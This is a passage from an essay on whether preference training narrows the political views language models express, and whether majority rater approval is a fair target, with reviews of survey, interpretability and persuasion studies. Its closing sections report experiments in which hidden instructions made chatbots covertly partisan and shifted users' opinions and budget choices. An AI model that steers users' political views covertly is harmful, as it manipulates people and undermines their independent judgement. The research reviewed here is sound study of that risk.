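A model can show one of these losses without the others. If it always answers B, A never appears alone, but every reader still sees the case against. If it always answers F but writes an excellent A on request, users who don't know the argument exists will probably never see it, though those who know to ask lose nothing. Studies of flattening usually measure only one or two of the four losses, so readers who assume they cover all four can easily overstate the results.

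### What survey answers can show

Early evidence came from comparing models with opinion polls. For *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probability each model gave to each option with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it. On most topics, the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. One of OpenAI's fine-tuned models, text-davinci-003, gave a probability of more than 99% to approval of President Joe Biden.

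This study measures whether a model states views less often than people hold them, and on the Biden question minority views disappeared almost entirely. Text-davinci-003 resembled liberals more than conservatives, but it matched even liberals less closely than ada, a small OpenAI model with no such fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did more than move the models towards one political camp. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one option will poorly match any group whose members disagree. Part of ada's good score may have come from spreading its probability almost evenly, which matches divided groups well, as already seen with Elle's reward models.

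Durmus and colleagues extended the method to other cultures in 2023 with the GlobalOpinionQA dataset. According to Nie and colleagues, both studies support the conclusion that RLHF concentrates probability on a few answers. The models in these studies are now several generations old, so the results show that flattening has happened but don't measure how severe it is today.

The multiple-choice format has a more lasting weakness: it forces a model to commit to an option, whereas a user who asks about the voting age can receive B. A model that writes B whenever it can will look one-sided on a survey that doesn't allow it. Santurkar and colleagues themselves describe their dataset as a probe and warn developers against training models to match it.

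### Fewer one-sided answers, more balanced ones

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) provides the main evidence against the idea that training simply removes minority views. The paper compares the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with the version Meta fine-tuned for chat. Each model answered each of 434 short questions on controversial topics five times. The chat model's five answers to a question shared about twice as much vocabulary as the base model's, which looks like a loss of variety.

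But when the researchers had GPT-4 sort the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other", the base model had mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model had shifted strongly towards "both". The chat model's answers were also about 11 times as long as the base model's. Much of the variety that had been spread over several runs now appeared within a single answer. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, the chat model had lost distributional pluralism and gained Overton pluralism.

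Lake and colleagues also checked whether the chat model had dropped anything useful. On 50 open-ended questions, GPT-4 judged how much of each base model answer the chat answer covered and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers containing material that the chat answer lacked tended to be unhelpful, and some were off-topic or not prose. The researchers conclude that the apparent narrowing comes largely from removing bad answers and combining good ones.

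This is good evidence that repetitive answers do not always mean lost views, but weaker evidence that minority views survive. If GPT-4 undervalues an unpopular argument, the method counts the loss of that argument as quality control. The label "both" does not show whether an answer presents each side as its supporters would, so the study cannot detect when the model states a view weakly. The controversial questions also include whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and "both" is not clearly a better answer to that than "no".

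In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) found a similar shift in a later model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and looked for its causes inside the model. The base and fine-tuned models each continued 84 openings, many of them political. The base model often took a side, though not always the same one. It completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and predicted that Medicare for All, a plan for universal public health insurance, would be a disaster. The fine-tuned model described both topics neutrally and set out the arguments on each side of the abortion debate.

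A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, Tam found a direction in the fine-tuned model's numbers that separates Republican tweets from Democratic ones very reliably. The fine-tuned model can therefore still distinguish the parties, even though its answers take no side. Tam also broke the numbers down into thousands of features and picked out five that seemed to stand for political content, such as attacks on Biden. Some of the five became active when the base model processed the openings, but none did in the fine-tuned model.

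Tam then added features while the models were writing. An anti-Biden feature made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the fine-tuned model still described them neutrally. In earlier work, however, pushing the fine-tuned model along the full partisan direction produced partisan text. Tam concludes that fine-tuning left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the output.

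The conclusion is plausible for this model, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. When Tam added a feature, both models' internal partisan scores shifted by the same amount, but this follows from the method's arithmetic and doesn't show that the models processed the feature alike. The partisan direction also came from the fine-tuned model, so the base model's position along it is hard to interpret. Llama 3.1's developers used direct preference optimisation without reinforcement learning, so the result may not apply to models trained with RLHF.

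### Asking for a missing view

Even if a model retains partisan knowledge, users may not be able to get at it. Few users can alter a model's internal numbers, and Tam did not test the obvious alternative, asking for one side's best case. Santurkar and colleagues came closer by telling models to answer as a member of a particular group, such as Democrats. Most models then matched the group better, but the gains were modest and every major gap remained. Choosing the option a typical Democrat would choose is a different skill from writing the strongest argument for it, so a model could fail this test and still write a good F or A.

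To prepare their study, Chua and colleagues used small models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google to write three responses to each prompt, one in agreement, one in disagreement and one balanced. On sensitive prompts, the responses sometimes converged on safe or hedged positions. This hints that newer models may be unable to express some views even when asked. However, the researchers mention the convergence only as a limitation and do not say how often it happened, and a better prompt might have prevented it.

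Nie and colleagues tested whether leading open and commercial models could count the distinct opinions in a passage, match arguments to the claims they supported, and decide which side a mixed passage favoured. The models often counted too many opinions and misread passages in which a writer concedes a point before rejecting it. A model that mistakes a concession for the writer's position could misreport that position in a balanced answer. But the tests measured reading, so they do not show how often models state a view badly.

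None of these studies directly measures whether a model describes a minority view in its opponents' words. A researcher could easily test this by asking people who oppose votes at 16 whether their half of answer B makes their case as they would make it, then asking supporters the same about the other half. A gap between the two groups' ratings would reveal a loss that counting "yes", "no" and "both" answers cannot detect.

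### Losses that began before fine-tuning

A finished model may rarely state a view for reasons other than optimisation. Suppose the starting model writes A in only 5% of runs because its pretraining text contained few arguments of that kind. Mild optimisation with $\beta = 1$ reduces A's share to about 3%. A second model starts with F and A equally common, and optimisation with $\beta = 8$ reduces A's share to about 4%. A is about equally rare in both finished models, but preference training caused nearly all of that rarity in the second and very little in the first.

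Weakening the optimisation would restore A in the second model, but could at best bring it back to 5% in the first. To go higher, the first developer would have to add examples of A before the reinforcement learning step, or use a method such as preference matching that doesn't pull the model towards its starting point.

Lake and colleagues provide some evidence that fine-tuning mostly selects from what a base model can already write. They gave base models a few sample answers and hints about content, and the resulting responses were about as similar to those of fine-tuned models as the fine-tuned models' responses were to one another. If fine-tuning adds little, a fine-tuned model is unlikely to make an argument that its base model could not. Developers can find out where a view was lost by sampling answers to the same contested questions from the base model and from each later version.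 Outsiders can do this only when a developer releases the earlier versions.

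## Whether majority approval is a sound standard

A developer might accept that training makes minority views rarer and see nothing wrong with it. When 60% of a country votes for one policy, the other 40% do not get two-fifths of a law. The best case for training towards approval follows the same thinking:

1. On a contested question, nobody can assume that any one answer is correct.
2. The model must still say something when a user asks.
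3. The approval of the people affected is the fairest way to choose what it says.
4. Raters' approval of a text stands for the approval of the people affected.
5. A developer should therefore train the model towards the answers that most raters approve of.

This argument doesn't require the developer to be right about the voting age, and it takes the decision away from a handful of employees. A pooled reward model works more like a Borda count, so it does not reliably find the majority's answer. Even if it did, it would still be an open question whether the majority's answer is the right thing to aim for.

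### Whether a majority is evidence of the truth

Contested questions may have no correct answer, or they may have one that nobody can demonstrate. Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that developers do not have to settle which. Gabriel borrows from John Rawls the idea that reasonable people continue to disagree about values even when they argue in good faith. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could not convince everyone of it, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on those who disagreed. Deferring to experts does not solve this problem because, as *Against Coercion* (2026) points out, there is no list of values that all moral philosophers, moral psychologists, legal scholars and medical ethicists would accept.

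But if a correct answer might exist, there could be a reason to follow the majority that has nothing to do with fairness, because the majority might be more likely to be right. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for this in 1785. Suppose $n$ voters, an odd number, choose between two answers. Each is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is

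$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{n-k}$$

| Voters | Each is right 55% of the time | Each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

If the members of a large group are each slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority will almost always be right, and the reverse holds if they are slightly more likely to be wrong. Suppose that 100 raters judge independently and 60 prefer the case for votes at 16 to the case against, when both seemed equally likely to be right beforehand. If each rater is right 55% of the time, the odds are now about 55 to 1 that the case for is right. If each is right 45% of the time, the same vote makes the odds about 55 to 1 that the case against is right. To interpret the vote, a developer has to know how often raters are right about such matters, and a contested question has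 no answer key to check them against.

Where a question has a known answer, people sometimes do worse than chance. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, cite surveys in which the median respondent in rich countries underestimated the share of the world's children who are vaccinated. Asking more people would only make that mistake look more certain. Moral questions offer a less direct test. Kazeev and Phan also cite surveys that found majorities rejecting homosexuality across much of the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, while majorities in much of western Europe accept it. If the question has a correct answer, some very large majorities are wrong about it, and the size of a majority does not show whether it is right. Gabriel adds that people in the past considered serious injustices acceptable and that people today may be making similar errors.

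The assumption that raters judge independently is also doubtful, because people who get their moral views from the same schools, religions and newspapers tend to make the same errors. Suppose 101 raters take their opinions from five newspapers, in groups of about 20, and each newspaper is right 55% of the time. Only five opinions are then independent, so the majority is right 59% of the time, compared with 84% if all 101 raters judged independently with the same accuracy. Mathematicians have extended Condorcet's theorem to voters who influence one another, but a shared bias still limits how much adding voters improves accuracy.

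The theorem gives a developer good reason to ask several raters whether an answer misquotes a law, since most careful readers will judge that correctly and their mistakes will differ. It gives no comparable reason to ask them whether 16 is too young, so any authority majority approval has on that question must come from fairness.

### Declining, describing and taking a side

A model that refuses to discuss the voting age cannot help a student write an essay about it. Refusing is also not neutral, because the developer has to decide which topics are too divisive to discuss, and people disagree about that. Kazeev and Phan treat refusal as a fallback for cases in which every answer would break a basic rule, which is true of few questions about the voting age.

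A model can also describe the dispute, as the balanced answer B does. The second premise is true if "say something" means giving a useful reply, but the argument needs it to mean taking a side. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write that a good assistant would help someone facing a hard choice make an informed decision, without pretending to know which option is better, and would stay agnostic about the result. They have personal decisions in mind, but the advice suits political questions at least as well, since the user may get to vote on them.

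Answers that describe a disagreement can also fail. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that models may write polished reconciliations where real disagreement remains, or retreat to safe abstractions that avoid deciding whose interests must yield. Even a good description requires decisions about which arguments to include and how much space to give each, so approval could still be used to choose among balanced answers.

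Some systems have to make a decision and cannot just describe the dispute. A model that moderates a website has to remove a borderline post or leave it up, and a model that ranks applicants for public housing has to put somebody first. The second premise is therefore more convincing for models that make decisions than for models that only answer questions. But decisions also affect people other than the user, so a mistaken rule does the most damage in these cases.

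### The democratic case for counting approval

Besides the claim that voting leads to better decisions, Gabriel lists several reasons why people value it: under majority rule more people live under rules they have endorsed, each person's vote counts equally, and a vote can make a decision legitimate. That legitimacy comes from people having actually endorsed the decision, which can make it binding in a way that good reasons alone would not.

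Kenneth May gave the equality argument a mathematical form in 1952. He proved that with two options, majority rule is the only decisive rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. A developer who overrides a majority of raters must therefore favour some people over others, favour one of the answers or sometimes ignore a changed vote.

AI researchers more often appeal to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out before criticising its use. Assume that each person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, so that a utility function $U_i$ can represent them, and that the AI system's preferences satisfy them too. Assume also that everyone has the same beliefs about the facts, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The system's utility function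 must then be a weighted sum:

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, U_i(x)$$

Here $w_i$ is the fixed weight that person $i$ receives.

Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining someone who has to choose without knowing which member of society they will be. Rawls used a similar device, the veil of ignorance, but reached a different conclusion. Suppose that in a group of 100, everyone values option B at 5, while 60 people value option F at 10 and the other 40 value it at 0. Harsanyi's chooser picks F because it has the higher average, 6 against 5. Someone who follows Rawls and looks first to the worst-off position picks B, because its lowest value is 5 and F's is 0. Not knowing who they will be makes the choice impartial, but it does not determine how much risk they should accept.

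The theorem gives little support to a pooled reward model, because choices between pairs of answers do not yield utilities that can be compared across people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that one person's preferences always fit a single scale, since people sometimes cannot compare two options.

The more basic difficulty is that majority rule is a way to make one decision for everyone, which a chatbot usually doesn't have to do. A country needs a single voting age, so some people won't get the one they want, and it is fairer for that to be the smaller group. A chatbot can give two users different answers about the voting age without creating any conflict between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that when a system's use has little effect on outsiders, people who disagree lose little if each has a system that follows their own goals.

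Working out who is affected is also harder than the third premise suggests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that could write copyrighted stories. Most say yes, but the question leaves out the writers of those stories, whom the researchers would consider giving a veto. On the voting age, 16- and 17-year-olds have the most at stake, but crowdwork platforms generally admit only adults. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that when raters judge whether a text is harmful, a developer might give priority to the people it would harm. Those people may know more about the harm, and a majority that doesn't notice a kind of insult will score it as harmless.

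Approval also reflects people's opinions about how others should live. Gabriel warns that a system that automatically counts such preferences may restrict those other people's freedom. Following the economist Amartya Sen, he adds that people who have had few opportunities may come to expect little, so the fact that they complain little is poor evidence that they are being treated fairly.

### Majority pressure and people who always lose

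Many defenders of democracy have worried about majorities that govern opinion as well as law. In *Democracy in America* (1835–1840), Alexis de Tocqueville observed that an American writer who crossed the limits set by majority opinion kept his legal rights but lost his audience and his career. He also argued that as people become more equal, they trust individual authorities less and public opinion more. John Stuart Mill made this pressure a main subject of *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that an unpopular opinion may be true, or may contain a part of the truth that the popular one lacks. Even if it is wrong, he argued, people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for their own view. He thought they should hear it from people who believe it rather than from its opponents.

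A language model that rarely argues against votes at 16 does not censor anyone, since opponents can still publish and readers can look for their work. How far Mill's warning applies depends on how many people get their arguments from the same few models. But his reasons for hearing the other side do not depend on censorship, and they apply to a user who only ever reads arguments in favour.

Majority rule is easier to accept when the losers can expect to win on other questions. Suppose 100 people face ten questions, each of which divides them 60 to 40. If their opinions on the ten questions are unrelated, a given person's chance of losing all ten is about 1 in 9,500. If the same 40 people are in the minority each time, they lose all ten. Political theorists call such a group a persistent minority. In *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994), the American legal scholar Lani Guinier argued that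 majority rule loses much of its claim to fairness when a fixed majority never has to take turns.

The average person gets their preferred answer on six questions out of ten in both cases, so average approval is the same for both. A pooled reward model does not distinguish them either, because it gives each answer one score and keeps no record of who was on the losing side. Religious and ethnic minorities are obvious candidates for losing repeatedly, since one set of beliefs or experiences often shapes people's views on many questions. To detect this, a developer would have to keep the raters' identities and count how often each group loses.

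People whose views repeatedly lose out in a model's answers have a fair complaint when those views are as reasonable as the ones that win. People who reject vaccines on false grounds also lose out repeatedly if the model reports the evidence correctly, but they have no fair complaint.

### Agreement on principles, or conflict in the open

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls looked for what he called an overlapping consensus. People with different religions and philosophies would agree on principles for one limited subject, each for their own reasons, and continue to disagree about the rest. Gabriel gives human rights as an example. Some people support them because they believe human life is sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have a good record of preventing harm.

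For a language model, this means seeking agreement on the rules for answering rather than on the answers. Supporters and opponents of votes at 16 will not agree on F or A, but they might agree that a model should get the turnout figures right, present each case as its supporters would, and write for either side on request. The developer would then not need to find out which side is larger.

Such agreement may be weaker than it looks. Gabriel discusses a review by Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that the documents converged on five principles but interpreted them in substantially different ways. The principles were transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. Companies had produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were under-represented. Gabriel concludes that it may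 be too early to speak of an overlapping consensus about AI. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that a global consensus has real value only if it results from deep and inclusive discussion, partly because people have a right to be heard and nobody has a monopoly on the truth.

Human rights have clearer content, but Gabriel sees a trade-off there too. Rights not to be harmed have wide support but leave most questions open. Rights to goods such as health care would give a model more guidance but have less support. Neither kind determines how much space an answer about the voting age should give to a view that 3% of people hold.

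The political theorist Chantal Mouffe rejects consensus as a goal. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) she argues that every consensus excludes somebody and reflects who had the power to define what counts as reasonable. Calling the consensus neutral hides the exclusion and makes it harder to challenge. She thinks democracy should keep conflict visible while turning enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. On this view, a model would do better to present F and A at full strength than to blend them into a position everyone can tolerate.

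Mouffe is persuasive about how to present political positions, but a developer who accepts her argument must still choose which ones to present, and she does not claim otherwise. The people she counts as legitimate adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality, even if they interpret it differently, and she does not give the same standing to people who reject both. Her view and Rawls's therefore both need a boundary around which positions are legitimate. They differ mainly over whether that boundary can be impartial or is itself a political choice that people should be able to contest.

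### Approving a text and approving a position

Even if the approval of the people affected were the right standard, a developer would still have to show that raters' choices measure it. A rater who prefers F to A may support votes at 16, or may find F better written. Suppose 40 of 100 raters support the change and 60 oppose it. If all 40 supporters choose F and 15 opponents choose it for its quality, F wins 55 to 45 even though most raters reject its conclusion. Bakker and colleagues avoided this confusion by asking about agreement and quality separately. Standard comparisons combine the two. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that these comparisons also don't let raters separate their personal preference from their view of the public good.

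Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers have misdescribed the judgements they collect from raters. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method aligned a model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, but the raters were mostly applying criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind", as when someone says that a knife is a good knife without wanting to own it. Such judgements differ from all-things-considered preferences about what should happen.

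If raters are judging whether a text is a good answer, their disagreements may often be ordinary differences in judgement, and pooling their ratings is more reasonable. But then they have not voted on the underlying question, such as what the voting age should be, so the democratic argument for majority approval does not apply to any position the model takes. If they are choosing the position they share, the democratic argument is at least relevant, but the developer has to defend the result as a vote.

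Rating a model's answers differs from voting in ways that would remain even if the raters were a perfect sample of the public. Voters know which question their ballots will decide, can listen to a campaign and talk to people who disagree, and can usually reverse the result later. A rater compares two texts alone, for pay, under instructions from the company that will use the result, and the model doesn't change if the rater changes their mind a year later. Nobody elected the raters or asked the public to accept their decision, and the company seldom announces what they chose. An opinion poll with a perfect sample can show what people want, but a government cannot use the poll in place of a vote to pass a law.

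In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine three ways of choosing a model's values: crowdsourcing, RLHF, and constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles. They argue that where people reasonably disagree about morality, none of the three gives good enough reasons to think the output is right, or enough political legitimacy to justify it anyway. Their objection therefore applies to developers who write principles as well as to those who rely on raters.

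### Majorities that contradict themselves

Another problem is that even a proper vote could produce an inconsistent answer. An answer about the voting age makes several claims that depend on one another, and the majority views on the separate claims may contradict one another.

| Raters | "People of 16 are mature enough to vote." | "Everyone who is mature enough should have the vote." | "People of 16 should have the vote." |
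|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 33 | Yes | No | No |
| 33 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | **Yes** (67) | **Yes** (67) | **No** (66) |

Each rater's views are consistent. The second group thinks that voting also requires adult responsibilities, and the third thinks that 16 is too young. But a text that combined the three majority views would contradict itself, because it would state that 16-year-olds are mature enough to vote, that everyone mature enough should have the vote, and that 16-year-olds should not have it.

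Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can accept every consistent set of individual judgements, treat all individuals alike, apply the same rule to each claim separately and always produce a complete and consistent result. A group can escape the dilemma by voting only on the two reasons and drawing the conclusion from them, which gives 16-year-olds the vote, or by voting only on the conclusion, which does not. The raters' opinions are the same in both procedures, so whoever picks the procedure decides the outcome. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* states more generally that combining people's views cannot bypass deep commitments about values.

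Ordinary RLHF partly avoids the dilemma because raters compare whole answers, and most would reject one that contradicts itself. The risk is greater across a conversation. A user might ask first whether 16-year-olds are mature enough to vote, then whether maturity should be sufficient, and finally what the voting age should be. A model trained on separate comparisons for each question could give the popular answer every time and contradict itself by the third. The contradiction would be a real fault, even though each answer had majority approval.

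### What might replace preference matching

Several philosophers and AI researchers conclude that developers should treat approval as evidence about what a model ought to do, not as the thing to maximise. *Justice After Identity* puts it in those terms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the rule a developer uses to combine judgements from the standard that makes an outcome right. A developer can use majority labels because they are cheap and work well for a particular task, without believing that majority support makes an answer good. The fifth premise treats the rule as if it were the standard.

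Rival accounts propose different standards. Gabriel's 2020 paper argues for finding fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse. He proposes three ways to find them: seeking an overlapping consensus, asking what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and using democratic discussion and voting. In the third, people would vote on a model's basic principles rather than its answers. He expects people behind the veil to insist on safety and perhaps on human control. They might also oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out.

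*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) criticises two other popular targets, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, as incomplete because neither gives enough guidance to systems that work in many fields and affect many people. The abstract of a University of Oxford talk on the same theme describes the deeper fault as a failure to justify to the people affected what AI systems do. On this account, a principle is an appropriate target if a fair process produced it. A developer who accepted this account would have to be able to explain to an opponent of votes at 16 why the model answers as it does, and "most raters liked it" would not be enough.

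Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the standard should depend on the system's role. A general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, just as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. They think the people with a stake in each kind of system should negotiate its standards. They argue that people can debate a limited set of rules more easily than the details of training, and that companies with different interests can accept rules that benefit all of them. They also expect agreement on norms to be much easier than agreement on a scale for ranking every possible outcome.

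That expectation is plausible, but the paper has no experiment to support it, and negotiations can fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could then follow the norms people would hypothetically agree to. This makes the approach workable but loses part of its appeal, because a developer who estimates what people would accept has not obtained their consent. Gabriel's distinction between a justified principle and an endorsed one applies here. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops the idea of approximating an ideal agreement when a real negotiation would take too much time or information. It also acknowledges several candidates for that ideal, including the solution that nobody could reasonably reject and the one with the greatest total benefit. These can favour different answers, so the original dispute becomes a dispute about which ideal to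 use. *Against Coercion* also proposes a social contract, as a way to reach a stable set of values even if no objective list exists.

None of these accounts eliminates aggregation. Halpern and colleagues point out that a written set of principles is itself made by combining people's preferences, and that someone still has to resolve conflicts between the principles. But the accounts do move the decision to a stage where people can see what is at issue and argue about it, which is an improvement on thousands of private comparisons if the people affected take part.

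### Views that deserve no equal standing

Kazeev and Phan agree that majority approval is a bad target, but they also oppose giving every view its share. They argue that some values are harmful whether a majority or a minority holds them. They cite estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A model that faithfully represented human opinion would have to represent that belief. They make the same criticism of negotiated standards, since parties who hold harmful values may write them into the agreement.

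They propose a floor instead of representation. Developers should train a model to be competent, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above the floor, the model should adapt to its users' language and customs, and present the range of reasonable views wherever no external test shows one side to be right. They argue that the floor is not merely Western because accuracy can be checked against facts and competence against outcomes, whereas the only way to determine a population's view of gender roles is to count opinions.

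A standard that protects minority views does need some account of which views it protects, or it will protect the view that a minority has no right to exist. Some of the survey evidence is less convincing than this general point. Kazeev and Phan report that 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services, but someone can agree with that statement and hate that it is true. Their finding that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon call taking a bribe "never justifiable" is better evidence about values.

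The floor also excludes less than Kazeev and Phan suggest. By their count, hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, so requiring lawfulness does not rule out defending it there. Requiring accuracy rules out the claim that it does no harm, but not the opinion that obedience is worth the harm, because no measurement can refute a judgement about what matters more. By their own test, that opinion might be a legitimate disagreement. To exclude it, a developer would have to defend a moral principle, such as that children have a right not to be hit, to people who reject it. Gabriel, who appeals to human rights, faces this task openly.

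The objection changes little for the voting age. Both F and A can be accurate, honest and lawful, and Kazeev and Phan would have a model present both. Their argument matters most in borderline cases, where a developer has to decide whether a view is an unpopular answer to a contested question or a denial that some people count.

### Where the argument holds

The argument for majority approval is strongest when little depends on the answer, the developer knows whom it affects, and those people can change the result. For example, an allotment society with 60 members might have an assistant that advises newcomers. The members disagree about whether gardeners should use weedkiller, partly because some care more about neat plots and others care more about insects. When a newcomer asks what to do about weeds, the assistant has to recommend something. If 38 members want it to recommend hand-weeding,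 it is reasonable to train or instruct it to do so.

The premises behind majority approval that fail for a general assistant mostly hold here. The people who choose the answer will garden next to the newcomer. They can discuss it first, and the secretary can ask them about the policy itself instead of inferring it from which paragraph they liked. Bad advice does little harm, such as the loss of a few lettuces. The 22 who lose can raise the question again next year, and the minutes will record whether the same members lose on weedkiller, bonfires and hosepipes.

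The conditions can partly make up for one another. A large public chatbot can follow the majority taste of its raters on whether to open with a greeting, because a bad choice does little harm and a user can ask it to stop. A hospital's ethics committee deals with much higher stakes, but its members are known, they hear arguments, and they can revise a policy that goes badly. Gabriel similarly suggests that legitimacy may matter little for less powerful systems, while those that make decisions on a national or international scale may need people's active endorsement.

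If the allotment society, which has 60 members, sells its assistant to 500 other societies, most of the people who receive the assistant's advice will not have voted on it. The developer then has to poll the new users, let each society set its own policy, or have the assistant explain both sides.

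## One answer for many users: influence on opinion and change over time

A public chatbot's answer on the voting age reaches more people than the allotment society's assistant does when it recommends hand-weeding to a few newcomers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics.

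A bias has more effect when one model advises many people, even if no single conversation becomes more persuasive. Suppose a million people each ask an adviser about the voting age, and each ends up 0.4 points closer to the adviser's view on an 11-point scale. If they consult 1,000 human advisers whose views differ at random, most of the shifts cancel out, and average opinion typically moves by about 0.01 points. If they all consult one model, the average moves by 0.4 points. This effect occurs only if the model's answers change people's opinions, and it matters less if rival models lean in different directions or people soon return to their old views.

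### How far a conversation moves opinion

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, talk to GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made the model liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants gave their opinions on obscure topics such as covenant marriage, exchanged three to 20 messages with the model, and answered again. Most used the model like a search engine, and 81% began by asking what the topic was.

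On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who interacted with the conservative model had 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift, compared with those who interacted with the neutral one. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative model reduced support in both parties. The liberal model had no additional effect on those topics, apparently because the neutral model had already moved both parties in a liberal direction.

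In a second task, participants divided a city's budget. Democrats who talked to the conservative model moved an average of 5.7% of the budget away from education, and Republicans who talked to the liberal one moved 6.6% away from public safety. Recognising the bias did not reduce its effect. Fisher and colleagues measured these effects straight after the chat, so their results don't show whether the changes lasted.

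Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with human persuaders, most of them arguing for assigned positions on UK policy, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and followed up with participants afterwards. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the models moved people about 14 points further than a chat about a non-political subject did, and elite competitive debaters moved them about eight points further. When the researchers limited a model to human typing speed and short messages, it did no better than the debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate.

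Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again. The models' effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour too, but these may also fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment on charitable giving, the models' effect on a new donation was undetectable after about four and a half months.

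Most assistants aren't instructed to persuade anyone, so experiments with models that have no such instructions are closer to this case. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK talk aloud to GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The 616 participants included a control group who only recorded their own views. With no assigned stance, the model moved opinion by 0.37 points towards "not far enough" on an 11-point scale. It moved opinion by 0.96 points when instructed to hold that position, and by 0.38 points the other way when instructed to hold the opposite one.

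Frantzi and colleagues suspect that the model argues better for positions its training favours. It engaged with the reasoning of 83% of the people who disagreed with it when it defended "not far enough", but only 24.5% when it defended "too far". The researchers concede that there may be fewer good arguments for "too far". The study tested only one model, since retired, on one topic, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

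A larger study of ordinary chatbots is more reassuring. For *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk with six companies' models about 65 policy proposals or, in the control group, about travel. They compared the resulting changes in opinion with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which a representative sample reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues. Opinions tended to move in the same direction in both. Talking to chatbots about policy did not make people's views more alike in this study. The spread of opinion narrowed in the deliberative polls but widened slightly after the policy conversations with chatbots, although the widening did not differ significantly from the control group's.

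None of these experiments tested a model trained to voice a majority's view. Fisher and colleagues tested partisan models, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested assigned positions. Frantzi and colleagues found a lean in GPT-4o, but it was not clearly a majority's, since they cite a survey in which 47% of Britons thought women's equality had gone far enough. A model that argued for the majority's view would probably affect dissenters most, because people who already agree can't move much further toward it. In Frantzi and colleagues' study, the model given no stance did have more effect on people who disagreed with it. But *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, suggests that people with extreme views may harden them when a chatbot disagrees.

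The effect of repeated use is also unclear. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations in which people returned to one topic over four weeks, notes that researchers have mostly measured immediate changes after a single session. An effect of 1.9 points after ten months is small, but many people consult an assistant far more often than once in ten months.

### Whether rival assistants supply the variety

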